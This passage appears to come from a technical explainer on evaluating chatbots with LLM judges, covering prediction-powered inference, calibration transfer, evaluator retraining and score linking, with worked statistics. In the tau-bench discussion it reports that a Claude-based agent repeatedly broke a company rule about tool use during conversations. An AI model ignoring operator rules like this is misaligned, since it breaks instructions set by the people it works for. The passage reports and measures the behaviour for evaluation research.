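Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating separate error rates. The team averages the evaluator's scores over a large number of the chatbot's responses, has people rate a small random sample, and adds the average difference between the human ratings and the evaluator's scores on that sample:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

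Here $f$ is the evaluator's score, $y$ the human rating, $N$ the number of responses that only the evaluator scores, and $n$ the number that people rate as well. For the new chatbot, the evaluator's average is 80 per cent and the expected difference is −5 points, so the estimate is correct on average. The same method works for scores from 1 to 5.

The rated responses must be a random sample of the chatbot's current responses, or be weighted to correct for unequal sampling. Ratings of the old chatbot would also give the wrong correction in this example. They average 4 points above the evaluator's scores, so they would raise the new chatbot's score from 80 per cent to 84. A calibration also goes out of date if the evaluator or the raters change. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which corrects continuous scores, describes such changes after calibration as the main way these methods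 fail in production.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n}$$

With unlimited evaluator scores, the first term disappears. The evaluator then helps only if the differences $y - f$ vary less than the ratings $y$. For the old chatbot they do, with a variance of 0.1184 compared with 0.16. For the new chatbot, the evaluator disagrees with people on 20 per cent of responses, and the variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975. The variance of the ratings is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, so the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the evaluator.

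The tuned version solves this problem by giving the evaluator less weight:

$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average human rating in the sample, $\bar{f}_n$ is the evaluator's average on the same responses, and $\bar{f}_N$ is its average on the larger set. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the untuned estimate, and setting it to 0 gives the human ratings alone. The variance is smallest at

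$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

With unlimited evaluator scores, this is 0.61 for the old chatbot and 0.47 for the new one. Suppose people rate 200 of the new chatbot's responses and pass 78 per cent. The evaluator passes 84 per cent of the same 200 responses but only 80 per cent of all responses, so the sample was probably a little better than usual. The untuned method subtracts the full 4 points from the human pass rate, giving 74 per cent, while the tuned method subtracts 0.47 × 4, or 1.9 points, giving 76.1 per cent.

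At the best $\lambda$, the variance is $\text{Var}(y)(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human ratings and the evaluator's scores. The table compares the methods, again with unlimited evaluator scores. Dividing each figure by the number of human ratings gives the variance of the estimate.

| Method | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0.1600 | 0.1875 |
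| Error-rate correction, with the chatbot's own rates | 0.2122 | 0.8125 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 0.1184 | 0.1975 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.0912 | 0.1523 |

Tuning cuts the variance of the human-only estimate by 43 per cent for the old chatbot and 19 per cent for the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real 5-point gap between them, the team would need about 1,090 ratings per chatbot from people alone, or 765 with the tuned method. (This assumes a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and separate samples for the two chatbots.)

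The error-rate correction does worse than human ratings alone on both chatbots, even with the right error rates. It uses the ratings only to estimate the evaluator's mistakes, not as direct evidence of how many responses are good. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that an evaluator equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85.4 per cent of the time for this correction to beat human ratings alone. None of the seven evaluators they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

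The error-rate correction is attractive because it can reuse old ratings, but that reuse caused the problem in the example. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that adapting prediction-powered inference to reuse another model's ratings requires setting $\lambda$ to $1/J$, which turns it into the error-rate correction.

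Very small samples are risky even with the right method, because the team has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same ratings. When Jiapeng Li simulated audits of coding agents, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference 89.5 per cent of the time with 20 rated tasks and 94.4 per cent with 160.

### How many ratings the evaluator saves

The savings in practice are often smaller than in the example. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proposed essentially the tuned method, years before prediction-powered inference was named. On news summaries and answers to questions, using word-overlap metrics and a sentence-similarity score, the method cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13 per cent.

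Part of the reason was disagreement between raters. Let $\gamma$ be the variance due to rater noise divided by the variance in the quality of the responses, and let $\rho$ now be the metric's correlation with the average of many raters. The tuned method makes each human rating worth

$$\frac{1 + \gamma}{1 - \rho^2 + \gamma}$$

ratings without the metric. For the overall quality of summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would then make each rating worth 1.14, and even a perfect metric would only make it worth 2. People would still have to rate responses to find out how the metric's scale relates to theirs, and their ratings would be as noisy as ever.

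Better rating tasks can therefore save as much as better metrics. When Chaganty and colleagues had people edit each summary until it was acceptable, and used the amount of editing as the rating, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36. But each summary then cost about $0.40 to rate instead of $0.15, and the amount of editing a text needs doesn't exactly measure its quality. It could be a worse measure for dialogue, since a well-written reply can still be the wrong thing to say.

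LLM judges correlate better with people than word overlap does, but they can reduce the number of human ratings needed only so far when the chatbot is good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that the reduction is at most half when the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot gives a good response. This is because $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, can't exceed 0.5 under those conditions.

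The saving can shrink as chatbots improve, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new chatbot's responses are good 95 per cent of the time, and the evaluator still accepts 90 per cent of good responses and rejects 80 per cent of bad ones, as it did with the old chatbot. Its agreement with people rises slightly, from 88 to 89.5 per cent, but the saving drops from 43 per cent to 20. Most of the responses it rejects are now good, so a rejection is much weaker evidence that a response is bad.

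The two chatbots in the original example don't meet the condition for the limit, because the evaluator makes mistakes less often than they do. The savings are still less than half, as they were in most of the paper's experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, leading models giving right-or-wrong verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4 didn't save that much for any of the six models.

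Using the probability that the judge assigned to each answer, instead of its verdict, consistently increased the saving on MMLU, although Jiapeng Li found no consistent benefit with coding agents. The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the judge can compare the answer with a checked fact.

Without a human sample, high agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will rank chatbots correctly. If an evaluator agrees with people on 90 per cent of every chatbot's responses, its average score can be 10 points too high for one chatbot and 10 points too low for another. Its ranking is therefore only certain to be right for chatbots more than 20 points apart, and competing versions rarely differ by that much.

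**Rating replies to the same messages.** A team comparing two chatbots can save more human ratings by having people rate both chatbots' replies to the same messages than by using the evaluator. Much of the variation due to message difficulty then cancels out. In the example, if the human ratings of the two chatbots have a correlation of 0.5 across messages, people alone could detect the 5-point gap with about 550 messages instead of 1,090. This works best for single replies, because two conversations that start with the same message soon diverge.

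The evaluator helps less in a comparison of two versions of a system on the same tasks. The versions tend to succeed and fail together, so many of the differences in the evaluator's verdicts are its own mistakes. Jiapeng Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using software tests instead of human ratings. With 80 tasks, the confidence interval for the difference between two agents averaged 14.9 points wide without an evaluator, 14.2 with tuned prediction-powered inference and 19.8 with the untuned version. The tuned method therefore needs about 9 per cent fewer ratings than using no evaluator to reach the same width.

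### Do calibrations transfer between systems?

Jiapeng Li's study is the most direct test of whether error rates measured on one version still hold for the next. In it, agents repaired real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and judges saw each repair without the test results. Three judges and 20 pairs of versions gave 60 comparisons. The study also covers web agents from AgentRewardBench, with expert labels, and customer-service conversations from τ-bench. The table shows the average error in the difference between two agents, in percentage points.

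| Data | Judge's raw verdicts | Corrected with the other agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Web agents | 4.3 | 6.7 |

For the coding agents, correcting with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges were poor, with a typical $J$ between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction magnified every error several times. In simulations where the judges treated all agents alike, the correction still raised the average error by a factor of 1.7 from sampling noise alone, compared with 5.2 in the actual data. An outage kept Claude Opus 5.5 out of the main analysis, but on the repairs it did judge, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

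The judges' error rates varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5 and 95.0 per cent of failed repairs, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept a larger share of failures from stronger agents, even among failures on the same problem. The invented example has the same pattern, since its better-written mistakes were harder to reject. Software tests can be wrong, and a separate model disputed the test result for 23 per cent of the failures that most judges had accepted. But it didn't do so more often for stronger agents, so wrong tests probably don't explain the pattern.

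In τ-bench, which is closer to dialogue, two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o handled the same airline and retail requests, and a program checked whether each conversation left the company's database in the correct state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude's, but when judged by GPT-6 Sol, it was 17.8 points higher. Correcting one agent's scores with GPT-6 Sol's error rates on the other made all 16 comparisons worse, and the average error on the retail tasks reached 46 points.

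Claude's habit of breaking one company rule explains at least part of the reversal. The rule told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke it about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o about once in every two successful conversations. The database check doesn't cover this rule, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited it in 32 per cent of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge was arguably enforcing a real instruction, so the team would have to decide whether that instruction should count before correcting the scores. The study also covered only two agents, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

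*GAUGE* (2026), which studies judges of task-oriented agents talking to simulated users, also found that the apparent gains from recalibration were limited to the data used for fitting. Averaging four judges didn't help rank pairs of agents of nearly equal quality either. The average ranked 27 of 87 such pairs wrongly, the same as the best single judge, because the judges made the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise roughly halved the error rate on the remaining pairs.

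Fiedler found a similar reversal with exam questions. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, also missed the true value. One possible reason is that the labelled questions weren't typical of the rest.

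Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the models before sharing a calibration. In biology the difference was clear, with Mistral Large's $J$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the models were almost equally accurate.

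The check also needs labels for the new model, so sharing a calibration saves much less labelling. In the invented example, if people rate 100 of the new chatbot's responses, only about 25 will be bad, so the estimate of specificity has a margin of error of about 20 points. The check would usually detect a fall in specificity from 80 per cent to 50, but could easily miss a fall to 70.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) calibrated judges on three of the web agents in AgentRewardBench and tested the calibration on the fourth. On average, this improved predictions of whether individual tasks had succeeded, though the paper limits this result to the four agents it studied. On the same benchmark, Jiapeng Li found that transferred error rates made comparisons worse. Both results can hold because calibration can correct a judge's general overconfidence, which is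 similar for every agent, and still leave errors of a few points that differ between agents. Errors of that size hardly matter when predicting a single outcome, but they can reverse a close ranking.

A more ambitious approach learns what the evaluator's errors depend on. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses human comparisons of older models to estimate how a judge's bias varies with measurable features of the responses, then applies that estimate to a new model. If an evaluator overrates long replies and the new chatbot writes longer ones, this method could correct for the difference. It could correct the score of the chicken recipe only if the features included the user's diet.

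If the team has no time to rate any of the new chatbot's responses, it can still replace the single corrected figure with a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds constraints on the judge's error rates into the estimate. A simple version needs only the formula given at the start. Suppose the team believes that the evaluator still accepts 90 per cent of good responses, but that its specificity on the new chatbot could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent. The formula then gives a range of 75 to 85.7 per cent for the new chatbot's share of good responses. The old chatbot's 80 per cent lies inside that range, so the team can't yet tell which chatbot is better.

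## Updating the evaluator and keeping scores comparable

Correcting a chatbot's average score doesn't change the evaluator. It still gives the chicken recipe a 4.7, so it can't filter out bad replies, and every new chatbot needs another human sample. If the same errors keep turning up in audits, it makes sense to update the evaluator. But a 4.1 from the new evaluator may not mean the same as a 4.1 from the old one, so new scores may not be comparable with past ones.

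### Ways to update an evaluator

If the team can train the evaluator's weights, the most thorough option is to retrain it from the start on all the ratings, old and new, whenever a new chatbot arrives. The team has to keep all the old ratings, and each retraining takes more work than the last. If five chatbots arrive one after another, the evaluator trains on one chatbot's ratings, then two, and so on up to five, for a total of 15 sets of ratings, counting repeats.

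Fine-tuning continues from the current weights and uses only the newest ratings, so five chatbots need five sets of ratings. This risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes as the abrupt loss of what a network learned from one task when it trains on another. The loss happens because new training changes weights that the old task relied on. An evaluator fine-tuned on modern replies might get better at spotting replies that suggest chicken recipes to vegetarians but worse at spotting replies that are off topic.

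Adding a penalty during fine-tuning can preserve some of what the evaluator already learned. A team usually can't change the weights of a prompted LLM judge, but it can revise the prompt instead.

### Protecting what the evaluator already knows

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the 2016 paper introduced, lets unimportant weights change freely and holds important ones near their old values. Li and colleagues applied it to ADEM by training on the new chatbot's ratings to minimize

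$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(l_j - s_j)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The first part is the average squared difference between the evaluator's score $s_j$ and the human rating $l_j$ over the $J$ new responses. In the second part, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ before the update, $\theta_i$ is its value now, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The importance $F_i$ is

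$$F_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{old}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error on the old ratings. $F_i$ is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect that error. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and training would like to move two weights by 0.5 each. If one has an importance of 4, moving it adds 1.0 to the sum. If the other has an importance of 0.01, moving it adds only 0.0025, so training will mostly use that one to fit the new ratings.

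Li and colleagues computed $F_i$ only from the most recently added chatbot, so the formula doesn't directly protect what the evaluator learned from earlier ones. They partly compensated by raising $\lambda$ tenfold at every update.

This protection makes the new ratings harder to fit, because the protected weights can't move. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

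Variational continual learning (VCL) has the same aim but gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution learned from the old ratings becomes the starting point for training on the new ones, and a penalty grows as the new distribution moves away from it. If the old ratings left little doubt about a weight, its distribution is narrow and the penalty for moving it is larger.

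### Five updates of ADEM

Li and colleagues compared these methods on their five sources of forum replies, updating ADEM as each source arrived. The table shows the results after the update for the last source, the crowd workers. The right-hand column measures how well the evaluator's ranking of replies from the four earlier sources matches the ranking it gave when each source was new.

| Method | Correlation with people on the newest source | Correlation with the evaluator's earlier scores |
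|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.129 | 1.000 |
| Retraining on all ratings | 0.282 | 0.657 |
| Fine-tuning on new ratings | 0.380 | 0.506 |
| EWC | 0.346 | 0.688 |
| VCL | 0.331 | 0.741 |

All four update methods did much better than no update. Retraining did worst of the four, which Li and colleagues attribute to the need to fit all five sources at once. The random-order experiment supports this explanation. The retrieval system came last in that experiment, and the retrained evaluator reached 0.262 on it, while an evaluator trained on that system alone reached 0.370. ADEM's scoring formula is very simple, so a larger model might fit all the sources with less compromise.

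The 0.034 difference between fine-tuning and EWC on the newest source could be due to chance, since each source has only about 1,000 test replies. The two methods differ more clearly on the older sources. This table gives the final evaluators' correlations with human ratings on every source.

| Source of the replies | Fine-tuning | EWC | VCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.232 |
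| Network with attention | 0.415 | 0.460 | 0.388 |
| Network with keywords | 0.305 | 0.409 | 0.291 |
| Variational network (CVAE) | 0.190 | 0.260 | 0.196 |
| Human replies | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.336 | 0.288 |

EWC has the best average, and Li and colleagues found that it held up better than fine-tuning when there were fewer ratings. They don't report the retrained evaluator's results on each source, so readers can't tell whether EWC beat it overall.

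EWC didn't protect everything either. At the first update, its correlation on the retrieval system fell from 0.367 to 0.255, almost as much as under plain fine-tuning, where it fell from 0.376 to 0.245. VCL kept a correlation of 0.349, evidently in part because it learned much less from the update. On the network with attention, it reached 0.365, compared with 0.488 for EWC.

### Why agreement with earlier scores is not validity

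High agreement with an evaluator's earlier scores is reassuring only if those scores were right. The evaluator that Li and colleagues never updated agreed perfectly with its own earlier scores but hardly at all with people's ratings of the newest replies. If an update lowers the chicken recipe's score from 4.7 to 2, agreement with the earlier scores falls, as it should.

It also doesn't guarantee that averages remain comparable, because Li and colleagues used a rank correlation, which would still be 1.000 if an update lowered every score by a point.

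Repeated runs of an LLM judge can give the same false reassurance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on existing sets of paired answers. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it nearly always repeated its verdicts. But when it was shown each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge that ignored position. On JudgeBench, its chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21.

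A judge that always picked the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent, so Norman and colleagues recommend measuring position bias alongside consistency. They also recommend testing a judge on at least two datasets for this reason, one of human preferences and one with right or wrong answers.

### Retraining LLM judges

The best evidence on fine-tuned LLM judges comes from Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which used older, weak generators and newer, strong ones. They trained each judge afresh on answers from the strong generators instead of the weak ones, using the same amount of data. The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy, in percentage points.

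| Training method | Base model | Change on strong answers | Change on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | −1.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ministral 8B | +1.99 | −3.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 24B | +1.13 | −1.64 |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | +6.97 | +0.20 |
| DPO | Ministral 8B | +4.29 | +0.74 |
| DPO | Mistral 24B | +4.37 | −2.26 |
| Both | Llama 3.1 8B | +3.98 | −0.87 |
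| Both | Ministral 8B | +7.60 | +2.10 |
| Both | Mistral 24B | +5.93 | −2.89 |

All nine judges became more accurate on the strong answers. (According to the paper's text, Mistral 24B with DPO gained the most, but in its table of accuracies the largest gain is for Ministral 8B trained both ways.) On the weak answers, some judges became slightly less accurate and others improved.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, all six judges trained with DPO, alone or in combination, gained more on strong answers after retraining than they lost on weak ones. The three trained only by supervised fine-tuning lost more than they gained, and their gains were small enough to be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that retraining is beneficial across the board therefore holds only for the judges trained with DPO. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the gains on strong answers were smaller, from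 1.28 to 4.39 points, and accuracy on weak answers barely changed.

These judges learned only from strong answers. A team with several years of ratings would probably try training a judge on weak and strong answers together from the start, which Singh and colleagues didn't do.

One experiment tested continued training, in which a judge already trained on weak answers is trained further on strong ones. This experiment used only DPO. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

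| Base model | Answers judged | Before the update | After continued training | Trained afresh on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strong | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weak | 39.41 | 40.07 | 39.61 |
| Ministral 8B | Strong | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Ministral 8B | Weak | 56.41 | 55.28 | 57.15 |
| Mistral 24B | Strong | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |
| Mistral 24B | Weak | 68.56 | 66.83 | 66.30 |

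Continued training gave Llama about half the benefit of fresh training, Mistral about a sixth and Ministral none. Singh and colleagues call the result a more balanced adaptation because the gap between strong and weak answers narrowed for all three models. But Ministral's gap narrowed only because the judge got worse on weak answers, so a team that tracks the gap alone could mistake that decline for progress.

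The comparison is somewhat unfair to continued training, which made one pass over the strong answers, while fresh training made three. More passes might have helped. But when Singh and colleagues loosened the setting that keeps a judge close to its starting point, Ministral and Mistral did worse on both kinds of answer than before the update.

### Revising a judge's prompt

Changing a prompt takes no training, but a new prompt can overfit recent ratings, just as weights can. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on FairBotBench, which contains 600 German and English conversations with e-commerce chatbots. People had rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the judge had to predict the average of the three ratings for each turn.

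Each run presented 500 turns in sequence. The judge, either GPT-5.4-nano or Gemma 4, began with an untuned prompt, which software revised after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In one method, GPT-5.4 wrote 12 candidate scoring rubrics from recent ratings, and the software compared them with the current prompt on a small set of rated turns and kept the best. Other methods rewrote the instructions based on the judge's errors or added rated examples to the prompt.

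Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the distribution of human ratings after turn 214. The table shows how much four of the methods reduced the judge's average error compared with the untuned prompt, on one of three types of sequence. A negative figure means the tuned prompt did worse.

| Judge and method | Just before the shift | Just after the shift | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
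| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions and examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The rubric method more than halved GPT-5.4-nano's error before the shift, but afterwards made it larger than with no tuning. On another type of sequence, the same method went from a 55.2 per cent improvement to an error 77.7 per cent larger than the untuned prompt's. After the next revision the error was 106.4 per cent larger, but the last revision brought a 35.8 per cent improvement.

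Kleinkop and colleagues tested 12 combinations of judge and method. Over all three types of sequence, all 12 were better than the untuned prompt by the end, but ten had not returned to their level before the shift.

The schedule may explain why a revision could make things worse. At turn 265, the software drew its new candidates from turns 164 to 265, half of which came before the shift. It then chose among them using turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. Either of two changes would avoid this: choosing among the candidates using the newest ratings, or running both the tuned and untuned prompts on every audit sample and going back to the untuned one whenever the tuned one does worse.

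Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt more quickly, whenever the average error over the latest 20 ratings reached 0.4 points. With the rubric method, this lowered GPT-5.4-nano's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47, though they tested it on only one type of sequence.

All these results assume that a correct human rating arrives immediately after every turn, but real ratings arrive late and contain errors. If people rated only one response in 100, the judge would score about 5,100 responses with an outdated prompt during the 51 rated turns between the shift and the next revision. The shift was also only a change in the mix of ratings within one collection of conversations. A new chatbot with an unfamiliar style could be harder to adapt to.

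### Replacing the evaluator

Whichever method produced the new evaluator, the team needs a period in which it can still run the old one.

1. Fix the version of both evaluators. This covers the model, the prompt, the settings and the software that reads the output.
2. Have both evaluators score the same responses, drawn from old and new chatbots. Each should score some of them twice, to show how much its scores vary by themselves.
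3. Have people rate a random sample of those responses, none of which the team used to train the new evaluator or choose its prompt. Check which evaluator agrees with people better on each chatbot.
4. Compare the two evaluators' averages for each chatbot separately. If the difference is about the same for all of them, convert the new scores to the old scale.
5. If the difference varies, rescore the past chatbots' stored responses with the new evaluator.

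Keeping the evaluator's version fixed is harder with a hosted model, because the provider can change or withdraw it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score student essays in Portuguese and English. Between the Portuguese and English rounds, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4. The model then refused all 12 of the study's test essays, and the study has no usable English scores from it. A team that waits until the old evaluator is gone can't run it alongside the new one.

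Human ratings are necessary in step 3 because a larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of human judgements. Only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a reliable improvement, and only on two of the sets. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9 per cent against 77.9).

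Published rankings can't replace a team's own test, because a judge's rank can change with the benchmark. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct.

Scoring the same responses with both evaluators makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose people give 300 responses a pass or a fail. Both evaluators agree with them on 200 responses, only the new one agrees on 40, only the old one agrees on 22, and neither agrees on 38. The agreement rate is then 80 per cent for the new evaluator and 74 per cent for the old one. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, uses only the 62 responses where just one evaluator agreed with people. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Treating the two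 rates as if they came from separate samples would give about 8 per cent, and the team might wrongly conclude that there was no good evidence of an improvement.

Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many verdicts the software could read, and running the test only on responses where it could read both verdicts. Otherwise, a judge could seem more accurate because its unreadable verdicts, perhaps on the hardest responses, were excluded.

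### Linking the two scales

Converting scores from one evaluator version to the scale of another is called linking. A simple method matches the mean and the spread. If the old evaluator's scores on the shared responses have mean $m_{\text{old}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{old}}$, and the new evaluator's have $m_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$, then a new score $x$ becomes

$$x' = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\,(x - m_{\text{new}})$$

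In an invented example, both evaluators score 200 responses from an old chatbot and 200 from a new one. The old evaluator's scores have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the new evaluator's have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A new score of 4.1 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it converts to 3.8 + 0.8 = 4.6 on the old scale. A new score of 2.1 is one standard deviation below the mean, so it converts to 3.0.

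Over all 400 responses, the converted scores match the old ones perfectly in mean and spread. The averages for each chatbot don't match.

| Average score | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.15 |
| Old evaluator | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| New evaluator | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| New evaluator, converted | 3.88 | 3.72 | 3.8 |

The new evaluator penalizes recipes that don't fit the user's diet, which lowers the new chatbot's score by a full point and the old one's by only 0.4, so no single conversion fits both. If the team compares the old chatbot's stored average of 3.6 with the new chatbot's converted 3.72, the new chatbot seems slightly better, although people and the new evaluator both rate it lower.

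A separate conversion for each chatbot would be no better, because it would turn the new evaluator's averages back into 3.6 and 4.0, reproducing the old evaluator's mistake.

The check in step 4 would detect this. If the difference between the two evaluators' scores has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, its average over 200 responses has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the gap between 0.4 and 1.0 is far too large to be chance.

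### How well linking works in practice

On Sunkavalli's 977 Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, five changes of model version shifted the average score by anything from a 133-point drop to a 125-point rise. The largest drop came between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The newer version's correlation with human scores was slightly higher, at 0.53 against 0.51, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when one rater is generally stricter than the other. The two versions ranked the essays about equally well, so this was a change of scale, which converting the scores could largely correct.

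Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays shrank the false decline from 133 points to almost nothing on average, though a single set of 100 could still leave an error of up to about 13 points. Sunkavalli also used 100 such essays per judge to compare several ways of converting the judges' scores to the human scale, and tested them on other essays.

| Conversion | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
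|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Adding a constant | 160 |
| Linear conversion | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 178 |

The difference between the constant and the linear conversion could be chance. Matching percentiles is more flexible because it can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, but with so few essays it fitted quirks of the sample. No method removed most of the error, because a conversion can't correct disagreements over individual essays. Even after the best conversions, Amazon's Nova Lite put 26 per cent of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. A team that blocks chatbot replies below a certain score would have the same problem.

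Correcting scores by a single constant also fails if an evaluator's strictness varies with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli compared 11 judges with human raters on four sets of English essays. Relative to the human raters, all 11 were stricter on better essays in two sets, while most were more lenient on better essays in another. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with a second rater, so that random errors in the first rater's scores couldn't create the pattern.

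Zhang and Yang found the same weakness when they linked scores from successive versions of judges of research proposals. For Qwen, a linear conversion based on 40 or more proposals typically removed about three quarters of the difference between the versions' average scores. But even when based on all 220 proposals, the conversion accounted for less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual scores changed. Gemma's new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version had, and every conversion they tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did.

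A poor choice of shared responses can also make a conversion inaccurate. One of Zhang and Yang's conversions for Gemma multiplied differences between scores by 2.5, because the old version had scored all 24 anchor proposals within a two-point range. The conversion made the error in the average more than ten times as large when it was applied to other proposals. The shared responses should therefore cover the whole range of quality, and the team should test the conversion on responses left out of the calculation.

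Conversion can still help with decisions. After the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed in 33 per cent of cases about whether a proposal passed the threshold, and converting the scores cut this to 19 per cent. It couldn't restore the old ranking, because a conversion that always maps higher scores to higher scores leaves the order unchanged.

### Rescoring past chatbots

When one conversion doesn't fit every chatbot, the team can have the new evaluator rescore the past chatbots' responses. In the example, this gives 3.2 for the old chatbot and 3.0 for the new one, which is the right order. Rescoring 1,000 stored responses from each of 20 past chatbots means computing 20,000 scores, but it needs no human ratings beyond those in step 3. The team must have kept the full conversations, because a stored average can't be rescored.

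This is also why forgetting matters even if nobody uses the old chatbots any more. An evaluator fine-tuned only on the newest replies may rank them well but misjudge older ones. For example, fine-tuning ADEM on human replies cut its correlation on the CVAE's replies from 0.345 to 0.190. Rescoring with such an evaluator could make a new chatbot look like an improvement when only the evaluator's accuracy had changed. The human ratings in step 3 therefore have to include old chatbots, rated under the current guidelines.

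Rescoring puts every chatbot on the same evaluator's scale, but it doesn't correct for differences in what users asked. If last year's users mostly wanted recipes and this year's want legal advice, the average scores still reflect different tasks. The team can avoid much of this problem by testing every chatbot before release with the same set of opening messages. If the old conversations no longer exist and the conversion from old scores to new ones differs between chatbots, it is safest to mark a break in the record and start a new series.
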